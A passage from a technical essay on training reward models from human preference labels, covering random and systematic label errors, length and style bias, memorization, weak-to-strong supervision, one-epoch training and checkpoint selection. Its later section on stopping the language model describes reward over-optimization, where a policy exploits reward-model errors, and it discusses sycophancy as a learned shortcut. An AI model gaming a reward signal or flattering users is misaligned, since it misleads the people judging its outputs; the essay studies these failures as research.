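Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on this data for one epoch. For each of 128 new prompts, they used a reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and checked the true score of its choice. With both noiseless and noisy labels, the gain in true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training pairs. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1 percent with noisy ones. These percentages don't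 measure how much the noise reduced the gain.

Each response appeared in only one training pair, so the reward models could average out the noise only through features that different responses share. The result is good evidence that a reward model can learn shared preferences in a single epoch even when a third of the labels disagree with them, provided that most of those labels are on pairs where the difference is small.

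## Are systematic annotator errors learned early as well?

When wrong labels share a pattern, a model can learn them together without memorizing each one. Suppose all 20 flipped labels in the 100-pair example favour the longer response, while the two responses in each of the 80 clean pairs are equally long. We give the model one extra weight, v, for length, so the margin of a flipped pair is v − w plus its private weight.

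At the start, every pair pulls with a strength of 0.5. The 20 flipped pairs therefore pull v up with a combined strength of 10, twenty times the pull on any private weight. With the same step size as before, training goes like this:

| Step | Weight for answering, w | Weight for length, v | Private weight, flipped pair | Margin, clean pair | Margin, flipped pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
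| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.31 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.39 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0.06 | 1.38 | −0.15 |
| 13 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.07 | 1.53 | 0.03 |

From step 13, the model agrees with the flipped labels, whereas this took until about step 240 when the flipped labels had nothing in common. The errors also do more harm, because at step 14 v overtakes w and the model starts to rank long responses that fail to answer above short ones that do, in both new pairs and the training data. In the original example, memorized errors never changed the ranking of a new pair.

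In real data, length also varies among correctly labelled pairs. Suppose the response that answers the question is longer in 40 of the clean pairs and shorter in the other 40. Their effects on v cancel at the first step, so the pull on v is still 10, and after ten steps v is about 0.68. If the model compares two new responses that both answer the question, it gives the longer one a 0.66 probability of being preferred.

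This time, the model doesn't fit the wrong labels early. In 60 of the pairs, a short answer is paired with a longer response that fails to answer, and 40 of those labels correctly prefer the short answer. The shared weights settle where the short answer has a probability of two thirds, so the model still favors the short answer in the 20 mislabeled pairs and can fit their labels only through private weights. The wrong labels have a loss of 1.10 at this balance point, compared with 1.61 in the original example, so they are harder to spot.

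A model can therefore learn a bias early without fitting the errors that caused it, but it also fits those errors early if they outnumber the correct labels among similar pairs.

### Length and style in trained reward models

In the second version of the example, the labels favour the longer response in 60 of the 100 pairs. Labels in real datasets also favour longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three such datasets. WebGPT has human labels, Stack has technical questions with labels based on upvotes, and RLCD has good and bad responses generated by giving a language model different instructions. They trained one reward model on each dataset and another on a version balanced by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often.

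| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy, standard data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length, standard data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, always picking the longer response would be right 55.7 percent of the time, and the reward model did only six points better. Its scores for responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so length accounts for about half of their variation. This doesn't prove that the model gives length too much weight, because the correlation would also be high if the model had learned little else. The drop in accuracy to 52.6 percent after balancing suggests that it had learned little else.

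Balancing hardly changed the correlation on RLCD, so an excess of long winners can't be the only cause. The scores may depend on something that usually comes with length, such as the amount of detail. Some of this preference is legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative. The systematic error is the part that makes a longer answer win when it is worse, and a correlation can't isolate it.

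Singhal and colleagues also averaged each training pair's margin over all epochs after the first. Most averages were close to zero. The higher the average margin, the more often the chosen response was the longer one. In the overwhelming majority of pairs that the model confidently ranked against the label, the chosen response was the shorter one. So the pairs that the model failed to fit were mostly exceptions to the length rule, as in the second version of the example. But because the averages leave out the first epoch, they can't show when the model learned the rule.

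A language model trained on such scores learns to write longer responses. Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after reinforcement learning and found that factors other than length accounted for only 2 percent of the gain in reward on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. They then replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting language model beat the model it started from in 56 percent of simulated comparisons, compared with 58 percent for the one trained with the real reward model.

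Length and style still mislead newer reward models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used the curated Skywork data to train one based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and tested it on RM-Bench. The model chose the correct response 87.6 percent of the time when that response was also longer or more heavily formatted, 70.6 percent when both responses had the same style, and only 42.4 percent when the wrong response had the advantage in style. The last figure is below chance, so style outweighed correctness more often than not. The effect was strongest in mathematics, where accuracy fell to 21.4 percent, and almost absent on requests the model should refuse, where accuracy stayed at 96.9 percent.

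They then estimated how each training pair affected these results, reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent where style favoured the wrong response and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent where it favoured the correct one. Since the starting model and the pairs were the same, much of the bias must come from the weight given to particular pairs in training.

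The model also learns a legitimate preference from some of those pairs. With the new weights, accuracy on sensitive-sounding questions that deserve an answer fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent when the correct response had the advantage in style. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. In each of these pairs, the preferred response is longer, but it also answers a reasonable question. Both preferences influence the model from the first training step, so stopping early can't separate them.

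Reducing a bias is also harder than measuring it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and length in recent reward models. In one of these models, a correction meant to reduce length bias raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 on a benchmark the correction had not been fitted to. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that a model trained not to rely on length may rely more on sycophancy or a confident tone, because these features also help predict the labels. It cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference.

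None of these studies tracks a bias step by step. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by comparing two related reward models from OpenAssistant, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 marked features of every response in HH-RLHF, and the researchers estimated how many points each feature added to the score. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 points in the first model to 2.09 in the second, while its estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The preference for eloquent text therefore existed before any training on HH-RLHF labels, and it shrank as the model learned what those labels rewarded.

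The second model still ranked 26 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs against their labels. Where both models disagreed with the label, GPT-4 agreed with it only 34 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent where both models agreed with it. The second model had evidently not memorized many of the doubtful labels. However, GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, so we can't infer from the 34 percent how many of those labels are wrong.

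### What reward models memorize

If a model learns the length rule early, it has to fit exceptions to the rule some other way. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for these exceptions using the memorization score described earlier, which they call counterfactual memorization (CM).

They used two datasets in which the people who wrote the prompts also judged the responses. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from about 1,400 users, who rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, who picked the best of four responses from the same model each time. They based their reward models on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta.

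Most pairs had low scores because the models predicted their labels well whether or not they had trained on those pairs. To explain the higher scores, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small network to predict scores from 84 features of each response, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request, along with the datasets' information about users and models. The network explained 39 percent of the variation in scores on PRISM and 33 percent on Community.

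The first finding is that the models memorized strong preferences more than weak ones. The further apart a PRISM user rated two responses, the better the models fitted the label after training on the pair. Models that hadn't trained on the pair did little better on strong preferences than on weak ones, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since an ideal model would predict obvious preferences from general rules and memorize only the difficult cases. Part of the effect may come from the training loss, which included the difference in ratings for PRISM. But strong preferences also predicted memorization in Community, where users gave no ratings and the researchers estimated preference strength from repeated prompts.

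Second, the models memorized patterns that come from how the datasets were built. On PRISM, the best predictor of CM was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models had learned to favour the style of some of the 21 language models, and they memorized pairs in which a user preferred a response from a less favoured one. On Community, CM was high for users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote about similar topics to everyone else, in similar English, but almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

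Third, length is only one of several simple rules for which the reward models memorized exceptions. The models also tended to score more complex responses above simpler ones, and responses that complied with a request above refusals. They followed these rules more closely on new pairs than on training pairs.

A label that wrongly favours a longer answer may get a low CM score, even though a correct exception can get a high one. For example, if models give the wrong label a probability of 0.80 after training on the pair and 0.75 without it, CM is 0.05. The score measures how unexpected a label is, given the annotator habits the model has already learned. If a developer removed the pairs with the highest scores, or stopped training before the model fitted them, the model would miss many of the correct exceptions and still favour longer answers.

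The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. The sycophancy features contributed little to the predictions on either dataset. One of them, accepting the user's framing without question, was associated with high scores, but mainly because models did worse on new pairs in which only the chosen response had this feature. The models had apparently not learned to prefer such responses in general. This fits poorly with the idea that reward models readily learn to favour sycophancy, although a language model labelled these features and may have missed subtler forms.

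CM compares finished models, so it shows what a model had to memorize but not when. The training loss gives a rough indication of timing. It dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, which means the models already did better on pairs they had seen once than on pairs they had never seen. Some memorization therefore happened during the first epoch, even though held-out accuracy peaked at the end of it. By the end of the third epoch, accuracy had fallen from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community. Verhoeven and colleagues trained this long to make memorization easier to study.

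The study has other limits. Each pair's score is noisy because it relies on only five held-out models. The researchers held out whole users rather than individual pairs, so a score can reflect an unusual user as well as an unusual pair. They adapted a small model with LoRA, which tends to memorize less than training all the weights, although a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model on PRISM gave similar results. The features are statistically associated with the scores but may not cause them. Most importantly for our question, nobody checked which of the memorized labels were wrong.

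### Copying a weaker model's mistakes

To find out when a model learns systematic errors, researchers need labels whose systematic errors are known. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model (the supervisor) on half of a dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained a larger model (the student) on those labels. The supervisor computes its labels from the text, so its mistakes follow patterns that a student could learn.

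They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when trained on the original labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 61 percent and the ceiling is 70 percent, the student has recovered 10 percent of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

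One of the tasks was reward modelling on the preference data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and hardly ever more than 20 percent. When supervisor and student were similar in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the single epoch.

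The student saw each pair only once, so this decline can't come from repeated training on the same pairs. The student may have memorized some individual responses, which could appear in several pairs, but the decline more likely came from learning the supervisor's mistakes as a pattern. Burns and colleagues interpret it as overfitting to the supervisor's errors, which can happen even when a model doesn't overfit to particular examples. The student learned the real preference first, then the systematic errors later in the same epoch.

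The decline was fairly small. Stopping each student at its true peak raised PGR by about five percentage points. With a ten-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, that is half a point of accuracy. The researchers needed the original labels to find the peak, and a developer with only the supervisor's labels wouldn't have them. The original labels come from people, so a student also scores as correct when it learns the annotators' own systematic errors.

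On 22 language tasks, larger students agreed less often with the supervisor's wrong answers. On the preference data, overall agreement between student and supervisor also fell as student size increased. This may be because a large model already represents what people prefer and needs only a few labels to apply it, whereas the small supervisor's mistakes are unfamiliar to it and take more examples to learn.

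Human mistakes may be easier to copy because a language model learns from text written by people, so it may already represent their habits and misjudgements well. Burns and colleagues name this as a major difference between their experiments and people supervising very capable models. If a model already has an internal feature for "sounds convincing to a reader", a few hundred labels might be enough to connect that feature to the score.

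### Errors with the same rate but different patterns

An appendix to the same paper compares random errors with ones that a student can imitate. In the first experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions. The supervisors could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor's labels exactly, including the mistakes.

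Students trained on these labels ended up hardly more accurate than their supervisors. The researchers then replaced the supervisors' mistakes with the same number of random flips, and the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to that of the supervisor without the flips. Training averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, even though the same data contained both.

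A second experiment shows how the kind of error affects when students learn it. Burns and colleagues started with correct labels on the language tasks and changed as many as a small supervisor would get wrong, but chose which ones to change in different ways. They then tracked how well large students agreed with the labels during training.

| Which labels were wrong | What happened during training |
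|---|---|
| Random ones | The student often kept improving and didn't learn the errors |
| Those a small model gets wrong | The student often improved at first, then learned the errors |
| Those on the longest prompts | The student learned the errors much faster |

This is the most direct evidence on the question. With the same number of wrong labels, students learned the errors fastest when a single obvious feature predicted them, and took longer to learn a small model's more complicated mistakes. But these tasks involve classifying single texts, not comparing responses. The length errors were also as consistent as possible, because the researchers flipped the labels on all the longest prompts. Annotators who choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time give a much weaker signal, and many of those choices are correct.

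In the last experiment, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to the prompt with a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, so the students learned almost nothing except to repeat the stated opinion. Preference data can contain a similar shortcut. If a prompt reveals what the user believes and users tend to choose responses that agree with them, a reward model can predict many labels without judging whether either response is true.

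### Patterns that hold in only one dataset

Later work confirms that weak supervisors' errors limit what a stronger model learns, but it does not show that overfitting to those errors causes all of the lost accuracy. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B solve school mathematics problems and trained Llama 3 70B on its solutions. The larger model recovered only 7 percent of the performance gap. When they kept only problems on which the smaller model usually gave the same answer across repeated attempts, the larger model recovered 99 percent of the gap and its accuracy rose from 75.2 to 80.3 percent.

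They attribute the poor first result to overfitting on wrong answers, but they report accuracy only after training. A further round, in which the larger model solved some of the discarded problems itself, raised PGR to 120 percent, meaning the model did better than one trained entirely on correct reference solutions. Removing errors therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the way the solutions were written may also have helped. This result is hard to apply to reward models because preference labels have no written reasoning to improve.

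In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a student reward model learns on one preference dataset still holds on another. They used three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness, with supervisors of 1 to 2 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. Students trained in the standard way were on average only 1.0 points less accurate than the ceiling on new pairs from the training dataset, but 6.4 points less accurate on the other datasets of the same type.

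The supervisors' errors explain little of this larger gap, since Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of its 6.4 points to the weak labels. The other five or so also appeared when the student trained on the datasets' original labels. A model evidently learns many patterns that hold in one dataset but not in another, whoever supplies the labels. The favoured writing styles in PRISM are probably an example.

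Such patterns need not be errors, since annotators in two projects may have followed different instructions or wanted different things. Le and colleagues note that their datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules at once, so they can't say which difference matters most. But held-out pairs from the same dataset contain the same patterns as the training pairs, so a model that learns them looks more accurate there. In one of their comparisons, a student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF appeared to recover 1,538 percent of the gap on that dataset, a figure inflated because the gap was very small. The same student did slightly worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

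## Does stopping early protect reward models in practice?

Developers usually train a reward model for a single epoch because a second one often makes it worse on held-out pairs. The model may be learning real preferences in the first epoch and memorizing annotator errors in the second, but overfitting after one epoch can have other causes, and the reports that support this practice rarely investigate the cause.

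### The one-epoch habit

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to train the reward model and the language model as one network. The language model needed 2 million training episodes, but the reward model had at most 60,000 labelled samples and would have overfit by repeating them for many epochs. A year later, OpenAI trained the reward models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* for one epoch.

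Ouyang and colleagues reported overfitting more clearly for InstructGPT. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference, but training for multiple epochs quickly caused "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". Anthropic typically used one epoch for the reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Meta also used one epoch for *Llama 2*, after finding in earlier experiments that longer training "can lead to over-fitting". *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023) reports that overfitting generally occurred after one epoch.

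Reports from 2025 mostly agree that stopping early protects reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that its 72-billion-parameter reward model performed best when trained for a single epoch rather than longer. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports that high memorization causes "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch" over the same data. Cohere therefore trained its reward model in two stages on different data. The first was one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, which several other reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples. The final model scored 92.7 percent on RewardBench, but without a comparison model trained the ordinary way, the score doesn't show how much the two stages helped.

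These reports aren't all independent evidence. *HelpSteer3* (2025) justifies its single epoch by citing earlier papers, and the early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) followed an existing recipe in training for one epoch. The reports that did test longer training mostly describe the damage in a sentence. Verhoeven and colleagues give figures, which show accuracy dropping by only two or three points by the end of the third epoch.

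### Longer training without much harm

The main evidence against a strict one-epoch rule comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four for most prompts. They trained many reward models, varying the base model, dataset, learning rate and number of epochs. They reported the best run for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of these 18 runs lasted two epochs. If the second epoch made no difference and they had tried both lengths equally often, we'd expect about nine. The result suggests that a second epoch is often harmless, but not that it generally helps.

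They also used 17 of their reward models in reinforcement learning and found that training for more than one epoch didn't inherently hurt the resulting language model. Moderate damage from overfitting could easily have gone unnoticed, though, because reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models.

Other researchers have used held-out data to decide when to stop. Singhal and colleagues trained until evaluation accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs, and saw no significant fall in accuracy even after five. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), the validation loss of reward models trained with LoRA levelled off during the second epoch, and a third brought no further improvement. The researchers trained for only one epoch when they updated all the weights, because they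 considered such models more prone to overfitting. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trained a preference reward model for 30 epochs, but on only 2,835 examples, so the whole run involved fewer training examples, counting repeats, than one epoch on HH-RLHF.

Some of the conflict may arise because one study measured loss and another measured accuracy. In the 100-pair example with random errors, the model becomes overconfident but still ranks every new pair correctly. On new pairs with the same 20 percent error rate, its average loss rises from 0.50 when the shared weight first balances the labels to 0.54 at step 1,000. Its accuracy doesn't change, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the overfitting that shows up in the loss.

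InstructGPT provides an example from an earlier stage of training, in which the language model learns to imitate responses written by people. Validation loss was lowest after one epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 because both the reward model's scores and human ratings of the responses kept improving.

### Overfitting without more errors

InstructGPT's reward model also overfitted within a single epoch when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparison pairs together. When annotators rank nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight of the 36 resulting pairs, so the model could be trained on the same response at eight different points in one epoch. When they instead put all pairs from a prompt into the same batch, the overfitting disappeared and validation accuracy improved.

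The labels were the same both times, so the difference came from how often the model trained on each response. Overfitting can therefore appear or disappear without any change in the number of wrong labels. The model may still have been memorizing errors, though. If an annotator ranks the worst of nine responses first, that one mistake produces eight wrong pairs, and a model that memorizes the response can fit them all.

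Models that learn from user behaviour can also get worse at the start of a second epoch. *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training in Pinterest Ads Conversion* (2025) describes models that predict whether people will buy a product after seeing an ad. Their labels record what users did, so they contain no annotator errors. When training began a second pass over 110 days of data, the test loss rose by 0.13 percent. The rise was larger for purchases after a click than for those after only a view. Clicks are rarer, so the model had fewer examples to learn from. These models are quite different from reward models, but the result fits the idea that sparse data alone can cause overfitting.

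### A thousand comparisons and one

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how this can happen with preference labels. In its example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so option 1 beats either of the others with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 but only one of options 1 and 3.

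Option 1 wins about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons, which puts its score about 1 point above option 2's, with a standard error of only about 0.07. The single comparison has a 27 percent chance of favouring option 3. If it does, its loss is 0.13 when option 3 is ahead by 2 points, 0.007 at 5 points and 0.00005 at 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and no other comparison of these options adds a loss that rises with the gap. Training to the minimum therefore widens the gap without limit, and option 3 appears to be the best of the three.

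No annotator made a mistake here. The better option loses 27 percent of the time, and with only one comparison, there were no other results to average out a loss. Zhu and colleagues also prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a problem of this kind in which the excess loss on new data can become arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 0.09. That is close to the chance that the rare comparison occurs exactly once and the better option loses it. If the comparison is expected to occur once, it occurs exactly once with a probability of about 0.37, and 0.37 × 0.27 is about 0.10.

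In this example, the model also learns the well-supported preference first. If we start all scores at zero and run gradient descent on the summed loss with a step size of 0.001, option 1's lead over option 2 reaches about 1 by step 10. Option 3 doesn't overtake option 1 until about step 600. A developer who stopped between those steps would choose the right option.

Zhu and colleagues offer a related explanation for why one or two epochs work well. After a single gradient step, the scores differ in proportion to each option's wins minus its losses. These differences are about +461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and +1 for option 3, so one lucky win can't give option 3 the highest score. However, options 2 and 3 have very different scores even though they are equally good. Stopping this early therefore keeps the best option on top but doesn't score the others accurately. It also doesn't protect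 against systematic errors. If annotators consistently and wrongly preferred option 2 to option 1, option 2 would have the highest score from the first step.

Real preference data contains many rare comparisons, since most projects collect only one label for each pair of responses. A reward model can still average across pairs that share features, as in the 100-pair example, where the private weights behave like option 3. But one gradient step on the whole dataset is very different from an epoch of thousands of small updates, so the theorem doesn't explain why the limit should be one epoch in particular.

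Zhu and colleagues also tested this with actual reward models. They relabeled the HH-RLHF pairs by sampling from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, then trained models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With the usual loss, these models began to overfit after one to two epochs. No person supplied the new labels, so they contained no slips of attention. Overfitting after one epoch is therefore weak evidence that a dataset contains many annotator errors. It is better evidence that reward models can memorize labels that shared patterns in the data don't predict, whether or not those labels are mistakes.

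### Replacing hard labels with soft ones

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Each label starts as a hard target, with a probability of 1 for the chosen response. After every epoch, the method replaces it with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. In the reward-model experiments, the prediction had a weight of 0.7:

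new label = 0.3 × old label + 0.7 × predicted probability

The next table applies this to the invented pairs from the first section, with assumed predictions after the first epoch.

| Pair | Predicted probability of the label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair, correct label | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Boiling-point slip | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Correct preference for "No." over three paragraphs | 0.12 | 0.38 |
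| Leap-year pair, label wrongly favours the longer answer | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A new label below 0.5 favours the other response, so the method would correct the slip. But it would also reverse the legitimate preference for a short answer and leave the systematic error almost unchanged. The method's benefits depend on the model having learned the right things by the end of the first epoch.

In theory, the method works because scores and labels change at different speeds. When two options have been compared many times, their scores settle before the labels move much, whereas with few comparisons the labels move towards 0.5 first and the scores stay close together. This is guaranteed only for a limited period. If each option wins some of the comparisons, the scores and labels stop changing only when the scores are equal and the labels are at 0.5. Running the procedure forever would therefore erase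 the real preference too, so it still has to be stopped early, though the exact stopping point matters less.

Where the labels were random, test loss eventually rose with the usual method but kept falling with smoothing. This happened both in simulations with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons and in reward models trained on the relabelled HH-RLHF pairs. Part of this stability may come from returning to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch, which Zhu and colleagues found helpful. They acknowledge that bias in human preferences could also contribute to overfitting, but their experiments don't test for it because they treat the larger reward model's preferences as the truth.

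Cohere uses soft labels in a simpler way, with a target of 0.999 for its most reliable labels and 0.5 for reliable ties. With a target of 1, a larger margin always lowers the loss, but with 0.999 the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9. This prevents a single comparison from pushing a score towards infinity, but a model can still memorize a wrong label with a margin of 6.9.

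### Choosing a checkpoint with imperfect labels

The early-stopping theorem for image networks guarantees a good stopping point under its assumptions, but a developer still has to find it. If the validation labels contain random errors at a rate of e, then on average

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

With e = 0.25, an improvement from 80 to 84 percent appears as one from 65 to 67 percent. The better checkpoint still tends to score higher, but the gap is half as large, so detecting it takes more data.

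Suppose the two checkpoints rank 10 percent of the validation pairs differently, with the better one right on 7 percent of all pairs and the other on 3 percent. With perfect labels, about 250 validation pairs are enough to make the four-point gap twice its standard error. If 25 percent of the labels are wrong at random, it takes about 1,000. The number of pairs needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the label error rate, so at 40 percent errors it would be about 6,000.

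Validation loss behaves differently, because it also penalizes confidence. If a model gives the better response a margin of m, a wrong label raises the loss on that pair by exactly m. The average loss is therefore the loss on correct labels plus e × m. At an error rate of 25 percent:

| Margin in favour of the better response | Loss on correct labels | Loss with 25% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
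| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Both models rank the pair correctly, and the second does better on correct labels, but the noisy validation loss is lower for the first. A developer who stops at the lowest validation loss may therefore stop well before accuracy peaks. In *HelpSteer3*, for example, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss came at step 80 of 94 in a single epoch of training. This doesn't show that the model had begun to rank more pairs wrongly.

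For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI reduced the noise in the validation set used to select reward models. Labelers rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the researchers kept only the labels above a threshold, set separately for each labeler, where they expected 80 percent agreement with their own choices. Average agreement with the researchers on the training data was about 73 percent. If we treat the researchers' choices as correct, the filter lowers the error rate from 27 to 20 percent and cuts the number of pairs needed by about 40 percent. But confident labels tend to come from easy pairs, so the filtered set is less able to show whether a model is still improving on hard ones.

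Systematic errors can't be averaged out if the training and validation sets share them. Suppose 80 percent of the validation labels are correct and the other 20 percent wrongly favour the longer response. Between two checkpoints, the model improves a little on the first group and learns the annotators' preference for length:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rankings where the label is correct | 85% | 88% |
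| Correct rankings where the label wrongly favours length | 85% | 40% |
| True accuracy | 85% | 78% |
| Measured accuracy | 71% | 82% |

Measured accuracy rises by 11 points while true accuracy falls by 7. A larger validation set would make the developer more certain of the wrong choice. Burns and colleagues faced the same problem in their weak-to-strong experiments, where finding the peak in true accuracy required labels that the supervisor hadn't produced.

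Validating on labels from other annotators helps to some extent. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent for the group left out and 72.4 percent for labelers whose other judgments were in the training data. Some of what the models learned was therefore specific to particular labelers and wouldn't raise accuracy on a validation set from new labelers, though learning a bias that both groups share still would.

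Verified answers avoid more of these biases. For the mathematics questions in *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues found the correct responses by majority vote and then checked every one by hand. Such validation pairs can reveal a preference for long, wrong answers even if most annotators share it. But they exist mainly for questions with a definite answer, so a developer can't use them to judge when a model has learned the right tone for a condolence note.

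### Using the first epoch as a validation set

A developer can also get a held-out measurement from the training data. During the first epoch, the loss on each pair just before the model trains on it measures how well the model predicts a new label. Averaging this loss over successive batches gives a validation curve for the whole epoch without setting any pairs aside. Anthropic used the same reasoning in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where accuracy during the single epoch also indicated how performance would grow with dataset size.

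If the first-encounter loss is still falling at the end of the epoch, the model is still learning patterns that apply to new pairs, and more data would probably help. OpenAI's reward models for summaries gained about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy each time the training data doubled. In such cases, one-epoch training ends because the data has run out, whether or not the model has started to memorize errors. Doubling the dataset would double the length of a one-epoch run.

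From the second epoch on, the model trains on pairs it has already seen, so the training loss no longer measures how well it predicts new ones. This is why Verhoeven and colleagues saw the loss drop sharply at each epoch boundary. A developer can estimate how much the model has memorized by comparing its loss on pairs it has seen once with its loss on new pairs at the same point in training. Comparing a pair's first loss with its second isn't enough, because the model has also learned from other pairs in between.

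The first-encounter loss is a true held-out loss only if the pairs don't overlap. In Anthropic's data, a conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so a later pair could contain text the model had already trained on. InstructGPT's shuffled rankings had much more of this overlap. The first-encounter labels also contain the same systematic errors as the rest of the training data, so the loss may fall partly because the model is learning those errors.

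### Stopping the language model

Reinforcement learning needs a stopping point of its own, because the language model can over-optimize a reward model whose weights no longer change. We can see this in the three-option example by stopping the reward model soon after the unlucky comparison has put option 3 ahead. Suppose option 3 scores 0.2 above option 1, and option 1 scores 1 above option 2. The language model starts by choosing each option a third of the time, and a smaller penalty coefficient β allows more optimization:

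| β | How often the language model chooses option 1 |
|---|---|
| No optimization | 33% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 12% |

Light optimization helps because it mainly moves the language model away from option 2. Stronger optimization exploits the reward model's small error in favour of option 3. The reward model's average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect when this exploitation begins.

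*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports the same pattern with human judges. OpenAI optimized language models to different degrees against an earlier version of its reward model, and labelers compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. With more optimization, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this rise and fall as common and notes that larger reward models and more training data can reduce it.

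Choosing the best reward-model checkpoint doesn't prevent over-optimization. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with the usual loss and with smoothing, then used the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss from each for reinforcement learning. The true reward, as measured by the 6-billion-parameter model, still began to fall within a few thousand steps with the usual loss, but it continued to rise with smoothing.

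Anthropic tested for over-optimization by splitting its preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. It then optimized a language model against one reward model and scored the results with the other. If only the first reward model's score keeps rising, the language model is probably exploiting errors specific to that reward model, and training should stop. But if the annotators behind both halves favour long answers, both scores can keep rising as the responses get longer.

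## Can training loss be used to find wrong preference labels?

Small-loss selection tries to remove wrong labels from the dataset by dropping the pairs with the highest loss, whereas early stopping leaves them in and tries to end training before the model memorizes them. In the 100-pair example with random errors, the loss after ten steps is 0.25 on clean pairs and 1.42 on flipped ones. Dropping the 20 pairs with the highest loss at that point removes every flipped pair and no clean ones. By step 1,000 the losses are 0.04 and 0.19, and ordinary variation between real pairs could easily hide a gap that small. Developers therefore have to filter the pairs before the model memorizes much.

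### When a model filters its own data

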